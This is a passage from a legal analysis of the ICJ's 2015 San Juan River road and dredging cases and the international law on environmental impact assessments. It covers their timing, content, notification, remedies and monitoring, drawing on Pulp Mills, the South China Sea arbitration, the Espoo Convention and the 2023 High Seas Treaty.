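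Under the judgment, a state must carry out the assessment before construction starts. This is more lenient than the practitioners' definition and the International Law Commission's Article 7, which both put the assessment before the decision to go ahead. IISD (2026), a sustainable development research institute, also describes assessments as starting in the planning phase. Read literally, the Court's rule would let a government choose the route, sign the contracts and commission its EIA a month before digging. That assessment would meet the deadline but could hardly influence the design, and a later court could well decide that the government had failed to exercise due diligence in conducting it.

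Missing the deadline for one part of a project does not excuse a state from assessing the rest. The Court held, and Costa Rica accepted, that Costa Rica must still prepare an EIA for any further works on the road, or elsewhere along the river, that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm. The Court's 2025 climate opinion, quoted in IAIA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion*, also refers to EIAs for "proposed individual activities", which is consistent with assessment before work begins.

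### Did the Court judge Nicaragua with hindsight?

The Court judged the road by the risk at the end of 2010. It found later in the same judgment that the road supplied at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment and had caused no significant harm, but it did not excuse Costa Rica on that basis. It is much less clear which date the judges had in mind for the dredging.

John Dugard, whom Costa Rica had chosen as judge ad hoc (a judge whom a party chooses for one case when it has no national on the bench), thought that the Court had used hindsight in judging the dredging. *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard* calls this a "backward looking approach". He agreed that Costa Rica had broken the law over the road, but criticised the Court for not holding Nicaragua to the same standard. He confined his argument to the wetland and went through the evidence that the Court had summarised in a sentence.

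According to Dugard, Nicaragua's 2006 documents contained nothing about harm to Costa Rica. The environment ministry's instructions for the study did not require it to cover cross-border effects, and the study referred only to Nicaragua's own wetland. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement that the study contained a conclusion about the Colorado River. The disagreement does not extend to Costa Rica's wetland, because the Court did not cite anything about it from the 2006 study either.

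Dugard's second point was that the project had changed. Nicaragua's expert, Professor van Rhee, reported that Nicaragua had reduced the dredging programme since 2006. Costa Rica's expert, Professor Thorne, had at first described serious risks to the wetland. By 2015 he accepted that the smaller programme would probably do less damage, though he warned against expanding it to meet the original aim. The experts' broad agreement therefore concerned a smaller project than the one Nicaragua had planned.

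The Court also had evidence of risk that it did not discuss. The Ramsar mission had warned that dredging would alter the wetlands of both countries. Van Rhee had not seen the mission's report when Costa Rica's lawyers cross-examined him about it. William Sheate, the only EIA specialist to testify, said that a site's Ramsar listing should be enough by itself to require an assessment. Nicaragua had called him to testify against the road, but Dugard saw no reason why his evidence should not apply to Nicaragua's dredging as well. The Court had treated Ramsar status as increasing the risk from the road, but in paragraph 105 it did not mention that Costa Rica's wetland had the same status.

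The Court did have some evidence on the other side. Another of Nicaragua's experts, Professor Kondolf, wrote that the diversion of water would not endanger the Colorado "or the wetlands it feeds", and van Rhee thought dredging would help keep water flowing to the wetlands. Dugard himself conceded that the risk was less obvious and smaller than the risk from the road.

Experts at a trial can in principle help establish an earlier risk. The International Law Commission's test for risk is objective, and a hydrologist testifying in 2015 can explain what a competent colleague would have predicted in 2006. Testimony about how the project turned out is more problematic, because a project can be risky and still cause no harm, just as a driver can go through a red light without hitting anyone. The absence of harm is therefore weak evidence that the risk was low.

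The Court's conclusion about the flow of the Colorado looks sound. By the Court's account, Nicaragua had considered the question beforehand, and the experts later supported its answer. Nicaragua put the diversion at less than 2 per cent of the Colorado's water, and Costa Rica offered no higher figure. On the wetland, Nicaragua won on its experts' evidence at trial, since nothing in the judgment indicates that it had considered the effect on the wetland beforehand. Paragraph 105 is too brief to show whether the judges were assessing the risk as it stood in 2006 or relying on the lack of damage since.

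Dugard blamed the problem on the Court's decision to derive the duty to assess from due diligence. He argued that this lets a state say afterwards that no harm occurred and so it had nothing to be diligent about. He preferred to treat the EIA as an independent obligation. This explanation is less convincing than his reading of the evidence. The Court also derived Costa Rica's duty from due diligence, in paragraph 153, and there it looked at the risk beforehand without difficulty. Donoghue, who relied on due diligence even more heavily, held that it applies from the planning phase onwards. Either theory works if the judges fix the date at which they assess the risk and keep to it.

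### What the test rewards

The judgment requires states to find out whether a project is risky, but it sets no clear penalty for failing to do so. In both cases the Court evaluated the risk itself. It noted that Costa Rica had no proof of any screening, but the breach it declared was the failure to carry out an EIA. Nicaragua had apparently not screened for effects on the wetland, but this did not matter because the Court found no significant risk. A government that never screens a project can therefore escape liability if the project is later found to be low-risk.

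Skipping the assessment would still be unwise, because if judges later find that there was a risk, the state cannot go back and produce an assessment from before construction. Costa Rica lost in this way even though its road did little to the river. A cautious government would screen any substantial project near a border and keep the records, and the judgment gives governments a reasonably good incentive to do so.

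The test is less good at encouraging thorough screening. Nicaragua's domestic study reached a conclusion about its neighbour's river, and the Court did not examine how. The test might also tempt governments to divide a large project into parts that each look harmless. Craik (2019), in *The Duty to Cooperate in the Customary Law of Environmental Impact Assessment*, notes that developers have long defined projects piecemeal to avoid scrutiny. Nicaragua's promise to reassess before a substantial expansion guards against this on the San Juan, but the Court did not make it a general rule.

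### When the neighbour hears about it

The Court puts notifying the neighbouring state last in its order of steps. Costa Rica had suggested that a state might have to give notice before it carries out an EIA. Nicaragua maintained that the duty to notify arises only if the EIA indicates that significant harm is likely. The Court's formula is closer to Nicaragua's position and resembles Articles 8 and 9 of the International Law Commission's 2001 draft.

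Donoghue objected that the Court had given no reasons for this formula. She also thought the case was poorly suited to identifying a customary rule on notification, because each country was trying to hold the other to such a duty and neither had any reason to mention contrary state practice.

Her practical objection is harder to answer. The road threatened the San Juan, but only Nicaragua could take samples from the river or allow Costa Rica to take them, so it was difficult to see how Costa Rica could have assessed the effects there without asking first. The Espoo Convention avoids the problem by requiring notice before the assessment, so that the other country can take part. Costa Rica met the same obstacle when it tried to prove its own case. According to Dugard, Nicaragua refused Thorne access to the river and prevented Costa Rica from measuring the flow.

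Nicaragua did not have to notify Costa Rica because the dredging carried no significant risk. The Court also declined to examine whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had not carried out an EIA. Oddly, Costa Rica thus avoided a separate finding that it had failed to notify Nicaragua by skipping the assessment. The ESIL commentary considers two explanations. The Court may have thought that notification can become due only after an EIA has confirmed a risk, or that the missing EIA already proved a lack of diligence. The commentary finds the first more plausible because the Commission's draft has the same sequence.

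Craik thinks the problem arose because the Court based the EIA on the duty to prevent harm and ignored the duty to cooperate, which he considers equally well established. An EIA then becomes mainly a technical exercise for the state planning the project, and notice and consultation look like an afterthought. He thinks notice and consultation are central, because an EIA should also make a government take account of interests outside its borders.

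The Court held that the Ramsar Convention did not give either country an earlier duty to consult the other about a particular project. Article 5 does require parties to consult each other about carrying out their obligations under the convention, especially where they share a wetland or a water system. Dugard disagreed with the Court, and thought that Nicaragua should at least have sent Costa Rica a draft of the 2006 study and asked for comments. He applied the same standard to Costa Rica's road.

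That would also have made the argument about hindsight easier to settle, because Costa Rica could have pointed out in 2006 that the study did not cover its wetland, and Nicaragua's reply would have been on record before the dredging began.

Donoghue did not read the judgment as ruling out earlier notice. In her view, due diligence may require notice at other stages and on other subjects, such as how sensitive the neighbour's environment is. The Court's remarks about future road works are consistent with this. The Court noted that Nicaragua had promised to cooperate with Costa Rica in assessing the works' impact on the river, and added that Costa Rica would have to consult Nicaragua if the circumstances required.

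## Is skipping the assessment a breach even if no harm follows?

In the road case, the judges found unanimously that Costa Rica had broken international law by building without an environmental impact assessment, although Nicaragua had not proved any significant harm to its river. So a state can breach the duty to assess even if no significant harm is proved. Lawyers still disagree about why, and the court gave Nicaragua very little as a remedy.

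### The harm Nicaragua could not prove

Nicaragua's main expert estimated that the road sent between 190,000 and 250,000 tonnes of sediment into the San Juan River each year. Costa Rica put the figure at about 75,000 tonnes. Even the highest estimate was no more than 2 per cent of the roughly 13 million tonnes the river already carried each year, and the Court saw no need to choose between the experts.

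Nicaragua replied that the percentage was irrelevant. Citing the International Law Commission's commentary, it argued that harm is significant if it can be measured, and experts on both sides had estimated the amount of sediment. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument. The Commission had said that significant harm must be measurable, not that all measurable harm is significant. The San Juan also naturally carries a lot of sediment, nobody had set a legal limit for it, and Nicaragua had not shown that the river was near the point where a little more sediment would do damage.

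Nicaragua had little data to support the rest of its claim. It had no direct evidence that the riverbed had changed, no record of extra dredging and no study of the fish. The only measurements of the river came from a Nicaraguan government institute, which had sampled it in 2011, before most of the road existed, and again in 2012, during construction. These measurements showed no significant effect from the road. At the hearings Nicaragua stopped arguing that the road had harmed the river's wildlife and argued instead that it might.

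The Court therefore dismissed the claim that Costa Rica had breached its duty to prevent significant harm. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier reasoning, which derived the duty to assess from that duty. On that reasoning, it seems Costa Rica had breached either both duties or neither.

### A separate rule, or part of taking care?

One explanation is that assessment is a free-standing rule of customary law, so skipping it would be a breach even if no harm followed. Similarly, a landlord who skips a required boiler inspection breaks the law even if the boiler turns out to be sound.

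Under the other explanation, an assessment matters only as evidence. When a project damages a neighbour, a court asks whether the state took proper care, and a missing study suggests that it did not. If there is no damage, the court has no need to ask this, and a state that skipped the study has broken no law, though it was careless.

According to *The Obligation to Undertake an Environmental Assessment* (Ruozzi, 2017), Uruguay argued in *Pulp Mills* that procedural obligations are a means of complying with substantive ones, while Argentina argued that a procedural breach automatically entails a substantive one. The Court accepted neither position. It held that the two kinds of obligation are functionally linked, but that a state can be held responsible for breaching each one separately.

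Judge ad hoc Dugard made the fullest case for a free-standing rule in his separate opinion. In his view, the duty to assess is an obligation in its own right, and due diligence is the standard of care that applies when a state decides whether to assess, does the study and monitors the project afterwards. He pointed out that the Rio Declaration, the Espoo Convention, the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Commission's Article 7 all set out a duty to assess without mentioning due diligence. His practical reason was that due diligence is vague, so a state can claim to have satisfied it in any number of ways, while it is much harder to argue about whether an assessment exists.

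Dugard still had to show that this rule was custom. The Court had called it a requirement of "general international law", which is not among the sources listed in the Court's statute. He did not think the term could mean "general principles of law", the category Cançado Trindade had relied on in *Pulp Mills*, because such principles mostly supply rules of evidence and procedure, and it is doubtful whether a state can sue on one alone. He therefore took the Court to mean custom. He cited treaties, national laws, the writings of jurists and a 2011 opinion by the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal in support, and added that neither Costa Rica nor Nicaragua had denied the obligation.

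This evidence is uneven. A treaty that requires assessment shows that governments can create such a duty by agreement, but not that they have the duty without a treaty. The Court read the biodiversity convention as not creating such a duty at all. The seabed chamber provides better support because it expressly called the duty a general obligation under customary law, although it was building on *Pulp Mills*.

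Donoghue doubted that state practice supported a specific rule on EIA and started instead from due diligence, which she called the "governing primary norm". In a passage that the ESIL commentary quotes, she wrote that a failure of due diligence at the planning stage can make a state responsible "even in the absence of material damage", so a harmless outcome would not necessarily excuse skipping the assessment. She saw little use in the Court's distinction between procedural and substantive obligations. According to Ruozzi, Judge Owada also regarded assessment as one element of due diligence rather than a separate obligation.

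So whether the rule is independent and whether a breach requires harm are separate questions. Due diligence concerns conduct, and a government can be careless when construction starts, whether or not the river is later harmed. None of these three judges said that skipping an assessment matters only if harm follows. The best support for requiring harm is that the majority found no breach of the duty of prevention because Nicaragua had not proved any harm.

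The choice between Dugard and Donoghue would have made little difference to Costa Rica. If assessment is a separate rule, Nicaragua would have needed to show only that there was a risk and no assessment. If it is part of due diligence, Costa Rica could have argued that it took proper care in some other way, perhaps by having independent engineers check the drainage. That argument would probably have failed, because the Court had said in *Pulp Mills* that a state planning such works without an EIA has not exercised due diligence. The choice could matter more for activities that states have not traditionally assessed. On Donoghue's approach, the duty would apply once the risk was serious enough, whereas on Dugard's, someone would have to show that the customary rule covers the activity.

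Jutta Brunnée, the international lawyer who wrote the ESIL commentary, had always assumed that a state could breach both duties by failing to assess, and she reports that her colleagues commonly thought the same. After reading the judgment, she thinks the Court divides prevention into two duties. One is to take careful steps to *prevent* harm, which the Court deals with under procedure. The other is to take careful steps not to *cause* harm, which a state cannot breach until some harm occurs. Her reading removes the contradiction. She thinks the Court is clearly right that a state does not cause harm merely by being careless, but that the judgment obscures how procedure and due diligence fit together.

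Ruozzi goes further, arguing that the Court has always tied the duty to assess to due diligence or notification rather than treating it as independent, and has defined its content by reference to treaties or non-binding texts. As a result, it is unclear how far the duty extends, or even whether it is procedural or substantive. She thinks this makes the Court's reasoning less coherent and the duty less effective. She seems right about coherence, but the road case is some evidence against her on effectiveness, because all the judges found a breach even though they disagreed about where the duty came from.

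### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

The Court returned to the subject in its climate opinion, published in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). It explained that the duty to prevent significant harm has substantive elements, such as taking appropriate measures, and procedural ones, such as notifying other states (paragraph 289). A state must fulfil both to meet the standard of due diligence, but it can be held responsible for each separately. The Court added that the procedural obligations are distinct from the obligations to take substantive measures against a risk (paragraph 295).

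The Court is clearest later, in the part on legal consequences, where it says that state responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to the state, "whether the act causes harm or not". Damage and its causes matter when a court decides on reparation. The Court's examples of wrongful acts under customary law include a state's failure to conduct EIAs.

The evidence-only view is hard to reconcile with this. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but the judges were unanimous about the customary duty of prevention. In one sentence that favours the evidence-only view, the Court describes the wrongful act as conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of a state's obligations. But the Court was explaining there that emissions are not unlawful in themselves, and it stated the general rule plainly four paragraphs later.

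The opinion does not settle whether the duty to conduct an EIA is independent of due diligence. The Court discussed EIAs under the heading of due diligence, as Donoghue and Owada would have done. But it also listed failure to conduct them as a wrongful act, separate from failure to regulate emissions, which is close to what Dugard wanted.

### What the winners received

A state that breaches international law must stop if the breach is continuing, and a court may require it to promise not to repeat it. The state must also repair any injury through restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation or *satisfaction*, which is for injuries that cannot be valued in money. Satisfaction can be an apology, but is often just the court's formal declaration that the state acted unlawfully. Albania received such a declaration in the *Corfu Channel* case because the British navy had swept Albanian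 waters for mines without permission.

Nicaragua asked for a good deal more than a declaration.

| Nicaragua's request | Result | The Court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A declaration of breach | Granted for the missing assessment | This was the appropriate satisfaction |
| An end to continuing breaches | Refused | The missing assessment was not affecting Nicaragua's rights at the time and was unlikely to do so |
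| Restoration of the area | Refused | Restitution is for material injury, and Nicaragua had not proved significant harm |
| Compensation | Refused | Compensation is also for material injury |
| No future development without an assessment | Refused | The duty covers only risky activities, and there was no reason to expect Costa Rica to break the law |

Argentina had obtained no stronger remedy in *Pulp Mills*, where the breach was a failure to notify, not a missing assessment. It wanted the Orion mill dismantled, but the International Court of Justice (2010) held that declaring the breach was "appropriate satisfaction". With no pollution proved, the Court did not consider demolition a suitable remedy for the failure to notify.

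These refusals follow from the kind of injury involved. When a state skips an assessment, its neighbour loses the chance of a better-informed decision, and no court can restore that chance once the road is built. Tearing up the road would not produce the missing study, and digging along 108 km of riverbank might well put more earth into the water. Compensation requires a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and some damage, and Nicaragua had not proved the damage. In the other half of the judgment, by contrast, the Court held that Nicaragua had to compensate Costa Rica for the material damage it caused by digging channels through Costa Rican land. When the Court fixed the amount in 2018, it confirmed that damage to the environment is itself compensable.

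The Court's refusal to make an order about future works is harder to defend. Nicaragua's request covered any development in the area, risky or not, and the Court was right that the duty does not go that far. But it could have made a narrower order. It had accepted in its reasoning that Costa Rica must assess further risky works, but it left this out of its formal orders. Instead, it relied on its 2009 judgment on navigation rights, under which it presumes that a state will act in good faith and not repeat conduct the Court has declared wrongful, and orders guarantees against repetition only in special circumstances.

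### Does a declaration deter anyone?

Nicaragua's own conduct is a reason to doubt that presumption. In March 2011 the Court issued temporary orders covering the disputed territory. Nicaragua broke them in 2013 by digging two more channels and establishing a military presence there. It complied with a second set of orders that November, and the Court gave it credit for this when refusing Costa Rica's request for guarantees. If a binding order did not restrain a government, a declaration alone looks like a weak restraint. The comparison isn't exact, though, since governments tend to care more about territory than about impact studies.

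Being sued may have affected Costa Rica more than the judgment did. Nicaragua brought its case in December 2011. In February 2012 Costa Rica told the Ramsar wetlands secretariat about the stretch of road through its protected wetland, and in April it produced an environmental management plan. That year it also began work to reduce erosion, which came to include terracing slopes, digging drainage channels and replacing log bridges. It might have done all this anyway, because poor drainage was a problem for Costa Rica too. During the case, both governments also made commitments about future assessments.

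The penalty for skipping an assessment depends mostly on luck. Suppose an assessment would delay a road by a year, and a government builds without one. If the road proves harmless, the government can expect a declaration some years later that it breached its duty, but it keeps the road. If the road damages a neighbouring state's river, the government may have to pay compensation, and it will have no study to show that it took care. Without an assessment, the government is also badly placed to judge beforehand how likely that damage is.

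The neighbour also has little incentive to sue. Nicaragua waited four years for its declaration. Under the Court's statute each side normally pays its own costs, so a state that sues over a missing assessment but cannot prove harm should expect to lose money even if it wins.

Brunnée is more hopeful. She points out that a procedural breach is much easier to prove than pollution, and that holding states to these duties can prompt them to correct harmful conduct or take better precautions. This is most plausible while a government can still change its plans. The climate opinion may help, because the Court said there that ending a wrongful act may require a state to revoke the administrative measures that constitute it, and a permit issued without the necessary assessment could arguably be such a measure. But the neighbour would have to get to court before the builders finished, and even then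 the Court might refuse to suspend the work, as it did in *Pulp Mills*.

### No state can sue another without its consent

All of these remedies require a court to grant them. The ICJ can decide a dispute between two states only if both have consented, whether by agreeing to submit that particular dispute, by joining a treaty that sends such disputes to the Court, or by each declaring in advance that it generally accepts the Court's jurisdiction. The customary duty to assess also binds states that have not consented, but their neighbours cannot enforce it against them before the ICJ.

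The Court could decide Costa Rica's and Nicaragua's claims based on customary law alone because both states had given it much broader consent than the parties had in *Pulp Mills*. Jurisdiction in that case rested on a clause in the 1975 river treaty, which covered only disputes about that treaty. Costa Rica and Nicaragua both belonged to the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty on settling disputes in the Americas. Both had also made general declarations accepting jurisdiction, Costa Rica in 1973 and Nicaragua in 1929. Nicaragua had made its declaration to the Court's predecessor, but it was still valid, and neither government contested jurisdiction.

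The climate opinion had no defendant because it answered a legal question from the UN General Assembly. The Court therefore didn't need any state's consent, but it also didn't rule on whether any particular state had broken the law.

The Court said that every state owes all others its obligations to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, including the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm. A state that has suffered no injury may therefore demand that another stop breaching these obligations. It may also seek reparation on behalf of the injured state, though not for itself. But the Court can hear a claim only if the accused state has consented to its jurisdiction. A claim against a state that hosts AI developers would also need that consent.

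Where no court has jurisdiction, the neighbour can protest, negotiate or retaliate. International law allows an injured state to take proportionate countermeasures, which means suspending an obligation it owes to the wrongdoer. In its first written pleading in the road case, Nicaragua asked the Court to confirm that it could respond by suspending Costa Rica's right of navigation on the San Juan, but it had dropped the request by its next pleading. A state that retaliates without a ruling risks being wrong about the breach, which would make its own countermeasure unlawful.

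## Who decides what an assessment must contain?

Costa Rica lost the road case because it had no assessment to show the judges. A case would be harder to judge if the government had finished an assessment before construction began, but the assessment barely mentioned the country across the river. Whether that government had complied would depend on what the assessment had to contain and who decides that.

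In *Pulp Mills*, the Court left the specific content of an assessment mostly to each state, which can set it in legislation or when approving a project. A state may therefore write detailed rules for many kinds of project or separate instructions for each one. But the content must suit the project's nature, size and likely harm, so a report that is adequate for a jetty would not be adequate for an oil refinery. The state must also exercise due diligence, which concerns the quality of the work. A study that sampled a river only in the wet season could fail that requirement even if national law let the consultants choose the season.

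In 2015 the International Court of Justice quoted this passage again, and added that the content depends on the circumstances of each case. Donoghue thought the addition important, and read the new judgment as rejecting one party's argument that, under *Pulp Mills*, national law alone determines the content (a *renvoi*). National law also doesn't determine whether an assessment is required, and the Court rejected Costa Rica's reliance on an emergency exemption in its own law.

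Dugard was more specific about what national law can decide. It can settle which authority is responsible and the assessment's format, duration and procedure. But a document is not an EIA unless it connects the risk to the harm that could result and evaluates the possible cross-border harm, including harm to people, property and the environment. Dugard took these requirements from the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 7, and he rejected some lawyers' reading of *Pulp Mills* as meaning that the duty has no content of its own.

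Uruguay had accepted almost the same requirement in *Pulp Mills*, while arguing that international law imposed no other conditions on content. Since even the accused state conceded that an assessment must cover harm to its neighbour, it seems safe to treat this as a minimum. The minimum is low, but some real studies would not meet it. If Nicaragua's dredging had required an EIA, its 2006 study would probably have fallen short on harm to Costa Rica's wetland.

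Dugard also listed rules that he thought the 2015 judgment recognised as inherent in any EIA. Nearly all of them concern when a state must assess, how much risk triggers the duty and who has to prove that an assessment took place. Only the reminder about due diligence concerns what goes into the report.

### Can a weak study satisfy the duty?

Bhandari complained that the Court had not specified what a state must do in an EIA, and thought one could plausibly argue that international law sets no binding minimum standards for an assessment. On that view, a government could pass an undemanding law, commission a thin report that complies with it, and claim to have done everything required.

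Due diligence governs the content of an assessment. According to Dugard, a state that assesses without enough care may breach the duty to assess, just like a state that carries out no assessment. That is sound in principle, but it works only if judges are willing to examine the study closely. The Court found no breach based on an omission from an assessment in either *Pulp Mills* or its 2015 judgment.

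One of the Court's reasons for leaving the content open is also wrong on the facts. In paragraph 205 of *Pulp Mills*, it said that UNEP's 1987 principles gave no indication of the "minimum core components" of an assessment. Yet Principle 4 lists eight things that an assessment should include "at a minimum", and the Court itself cited one of them, on alternatives, five paragraphs later. The principles are not binding, so the Court might have reached the same conclusion anyway. But an international list did exist, and Bhandari used it as his main example of what a minimum could look like. It asks for:

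- a description of the proposed activity
- a description of the environment it might affect
- practical alternatives, as appropriate
- the likely or potential impacts of the activity and the alternatives, including indirect, cumulative and long-term effects
- measures to reduce the harm, with an assessment of those measures
- gaps in knowledge and uncertainties
- an indication of whether the activity is likely to affect another state, or an area beyond any state's jurisdiction
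- a brief summary in non-technical language

A competent consultant would do most of this without being told. Bhandari preferred the more demanding Espoo Convention and proposed it as the starting point for a worldwide treaty. But he acknowledged the criticism that Espoo's obligations come from the laws of highly developed countries, which makes other states less likely to join. He therefore intended his minimum to be one that every country could meet.

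He also wanted to use Espoo's list of activities that automatically need an assessment when a state proposes them near a border. The list includes motorways, large dams and pulp mills that produce at least 200 tonnes a day. Using it would stop governments from labelling their own projects harmless, though it determines when an assessment is needed rather than what it must contain.

Bhandari introduced his proposed standards as applying where no domestic legislation guides the assessment. Read literally, they would not help against a state with weak legislation, which is the problem he had just described. He probably meant them to apply more broadly, because he went on to call them criteria that states must follow. But they are one judge's suggestions, and the majority did not adopt them.

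Dugard suggested that other applicable treaties could also determine what an assessment must contain. The Ramsar Convention requires its parties to plan in a way that promotes the conservation of listed wetlands. He argued that Nicaragua's study therefore had to promote the conservation of Costa Rica's wetland as well as Nicaragua's own. The Court did not read the convention this way, but the approach is attractive because it relies on commitments the two states had already made.

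### What China produced for its artificial islands

The arbitrators in *The South China Sea Arbitration* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2016) examined a state's documents much more closely. The Philippines brought the case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and China refused to take part.

From the end of 2013, China created about 12.8 million square metres of land on seven coral reefs in the Spratly Islands, using millions of tons of dredged coral, rock and sand. If a state has reasonable grounds for believing that its planned activities may cause significant and harmful changes to the marine environment, Article 206 of the convention requires it to assess the potential effects "as far as practicable" and communicate reports of the results.

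According to Mongabay's *South China Sea ruling slams China for poaching, reef destruction* (2016), China claimed that the project had gone through a "science-based evaluation" and followed strict environmental standards. To find this evaluation, the tribunal reviewed statements by Chinese officials and scientists, asked the Philippines and its own independent experts to find others, and questioned China directly. China sent no environmental impact study. The main documents available were a statement and a longer report from China's State Oceanic Administration.

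The tribunal's experts, Dr Ferse and his colleagues, compared the claims in these documents with satellite and aerial images and with what scientists know about reefs. They thought the Chinese descriptions of conditions at the reefs were accurate, and noted that several Chinese studies had stressed the need to conserve the reefs. But they disagreed with almost all the claims about the effects of the construction.

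Chinese scientists wrote, for example, that the builders had tried to time the work to avoid the spawning periods of red snapper, tuna and bonito, but the images showed construction during those months. The scientists also wrote that, with effective measures, badly damaged reefs could begin to recover in 5 to 10 years and recover fully in 50 to 100. The experts replied that the construction had permanently destroyed large parts of the reefs, and that elsewhere the biggest corals would need more than a century to regrow, if they recovered at all. They cited a study of satellite images that found that up to 60 per cent of the shallow reef habitat at the seven sites had been lost.

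The Chinese scientists classed the reefs as "sub-healthy" both before and after the construction, and concluded that it had done no harm. That category is so broad that a reef can lose a great deal of coral and still be in it.

The Chinese documents covered the right subjects (impacts, protective measures and recovery), but their claims did not match the evidence, so a checklist would not have caught most of these problems. The documents also described work already under way or finished, the same defect as in Costa Rica's late studies of its road.

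The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal, applying Article 206, compared the documents with China's own 2002 EIA law, and they did not appear to meet that law's standards. They were also far less comprehensive than the assessments that other international courts had reviewed. But because Chinese officials had repeatedly insisted that thorough studies existed, the tribunal declined to find that China had made no assessment. It did not need that finding to hold China in breach, because China had communicated no assessment. Article 206 gives a state some discretion over whether and how to assess, but none over communicating the results.

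The finding is therefore narrower than the tribunal's criticism might suggest. The tribunal did not review a full Chinese assessment and find its contents inadequate. It also relied on a treaty clause about communication, whereas under customary law a state must notify its neighbour only if the assessment confirms a significant risk. Scanlon and Beckman (2018), in *Assessing Environmental Impact and the Duty to Cooperate*, have concerns about the tribunal's reasoning on assessment and think a different approach could have led to a stronger outcome for the marine environment.

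The tribunal's method is still useful because, if each state sets the content of its own assessments, a court can at least hold the state to its own standards. A government with a good EIA law would find it awkward to defend a much worse study for a project that affects foreigners. The method doesn't help against a state that has a bad EIA law or none at all.

### What states have agreed to include

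States that want more certainty can write the contents into a treaty. Appendix II to the Espoo Convention, for example, lists nine items that the assessment documents must contain as a minimum. The list largely overlaps with UNEP's, but it is binding and requires more. The documents must explain the project's purpose and cover the option of doing nothing, as well as reasonable alternatives, such as another site or technology, where appropriate. They should also outline plans for monitoring where appropriate.

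Espoo's most valuable addition is probably its requirement that an assessment state the methods of prediction, the assumptions behind them and the environmental data used. If Espoo had applied in *Pulp Mills*, Argentina would have been entitled to see Botnia's river model and its assumptions before Uruguay decided on the project, and could have objected then. The same rule would have exposed the reasoning behind "sub-healthy".

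Espoo also regulates who gets to read and discuss the assessment. The state of origin must give the public in the affected area of the other country an opportunity to participate equivalent to its own public's. It must also consult the other government, though that government has no veto. It must take due account of the assessment and the comments in its final decision, and send the affected state that decision with reasons. If the two governments disagree about whether significant harm is likely, an inquiry commission can consider the question.

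The newer model is the 2023 agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, often called the High Seas Treaty, which entered into force on 17 January 2026. It covers the waters and seabed that belong to no country, where there may be no neighbouring state to complain about a poor assessment.

Under Part IV of the agreement, an environmental impact assessment report must describe the planned activity and its location, the results of scoping, the existing state of the marine environment and the potential impacts, including cumulative ones. It must also cover measures to limit the harm, uncertainties, reasonable alternatives, follow-up and the public consultation, and include a non-technical summary. The state publishes the draft report through a central online clearing house. A Scientific and Technical Body set up under the agreement can then comment on it, and the state must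 consider its comments.

The state with jurisdiction or control over the activity still decides whether it goes ahead. Some governments wanted to give an international body a larger role, but they did not succeed. The conference of the parties, which must first meet within a year of the agreement's entry into force, can adopt more detailed standards or guidelines for assessments, so the minimum may rise without a new treaty.

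A court could use the two treaties' lists as evidence of what a careful government does, even against a state that has joined neither treaty. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court said that the current standards relevant to due diligence may come from non-binding norms as well as binding ones. A judge could therefore ask why a government left out something that most competent assessors include, without having to decide that Appendix II has become custom.

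### The case for leaving the content open

Donoghue thought the Court was wise not to lay down detailed rules in *Pulp Mills*. Leaving the content open lets states assess in different ways, as long as they take proper care to prevent harm. Projects also vary widely. An assessment of a dam needs a model of the river's flow, which would be pointless for most power lines.

States also differ in their resources, and the Court accepted in the climate opinion that a state's capabilities are a key factor in deciding how much diligence it owes. If a state lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it properly, its failure to take preventive measures may not be a breach. In practice, only rich countries could comply with a rule that required three-dimensional modelling of every river.

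Donoghue also doubted that the Court was equipped to survey national laws and practice on notification and consultation. She wrote that understanding US federal law on cross-border assessment alone would require studying legislation, extensive regulations, court decisions and the statements of several parts of the executive. A wider group of governments than Espoo's members dealt with the subject in the Rio Declaration, and the wording they could agree on was much more general. A judge who announced a long list of customary requirements would have trouble showing that most states accept it.

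These are good reasons not to impose Espoo's requirements on every country, but much weaker reasons to have no minimum. Even a poor country can state whether a dam might reduce the flow into the next country, and admit what it does not know. Expert help is often better than a lower standard. Under the 2023 agreement, a state with limited capacity can ask for advice from a roster of experts when it conducts or evaluates an assessment.

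The climate opinion keeps the government's discretion but limits it. In paragraph 300, the Court said that whether and how an element of due diligence applies in a particular situation "should be determined objectively", so a government's own opinion that its study was adequate is not decisive. A court can take a government's limited means into account, but they do not justify undue delay or a general exemption, and the standard rises as a country develops.

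In practice the state decides what an assessment must contain, and a court may later rule that it required too little. This arrangement is reasonable where a court has jurisdiction. Elsewhere the government effectively judges its own assessment, so it matters more whether outsiders can see the assessment and comment on it. The treaties require much more than customary law does on both points.

| | Customary law | Espoo Convention | 2023 biodiversity agreement |
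|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | No firm rule | Reasonable alternatives where appropriate, and the option of doing nothing | The report must describe how the state considered reasonable alternatives |
| Public participation | The Court found no duty in the texts Argentina cited, and left open whether one exists elsewhere | The affected public abroad has an opportunity equivalent to that of the public at home | The state must notify and consult other states and interested groups |
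| Review | No standing reviewer; a court with jurisdiction can ask whether the state took proper care | The affected state comments and is entitled to consultation; the state of origin decides | The Scientific and Technical Body can comment on the draft; the state decides |
| Publication | No general duty; the state must notify its neighbour where the assessment confirms a significant risk and consultation is needed to deal with it | The documents go to the affected state and its public in the area; the final decision goes to the affected state | The state publishes the report and its decision, including through the clearing house |

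## What must a state keep checking after the activity has begun?

An assessment is a forecast, and only measurements taken after the project starts can show whether it was right. The duty of *continuous monitoring*, as the Court called it, comes from one sentence at the end of paragraph 205 of *Pulp Mills*.

Monitoring is mandatory, and the words "where necessary, throughout the life of the project" limit only how long it lasts. A pulp mill discharges waste every day, so the state should probably monitor it until it closes. A road might need monitoring for only a few rainy seasons, until the slopes have settled.

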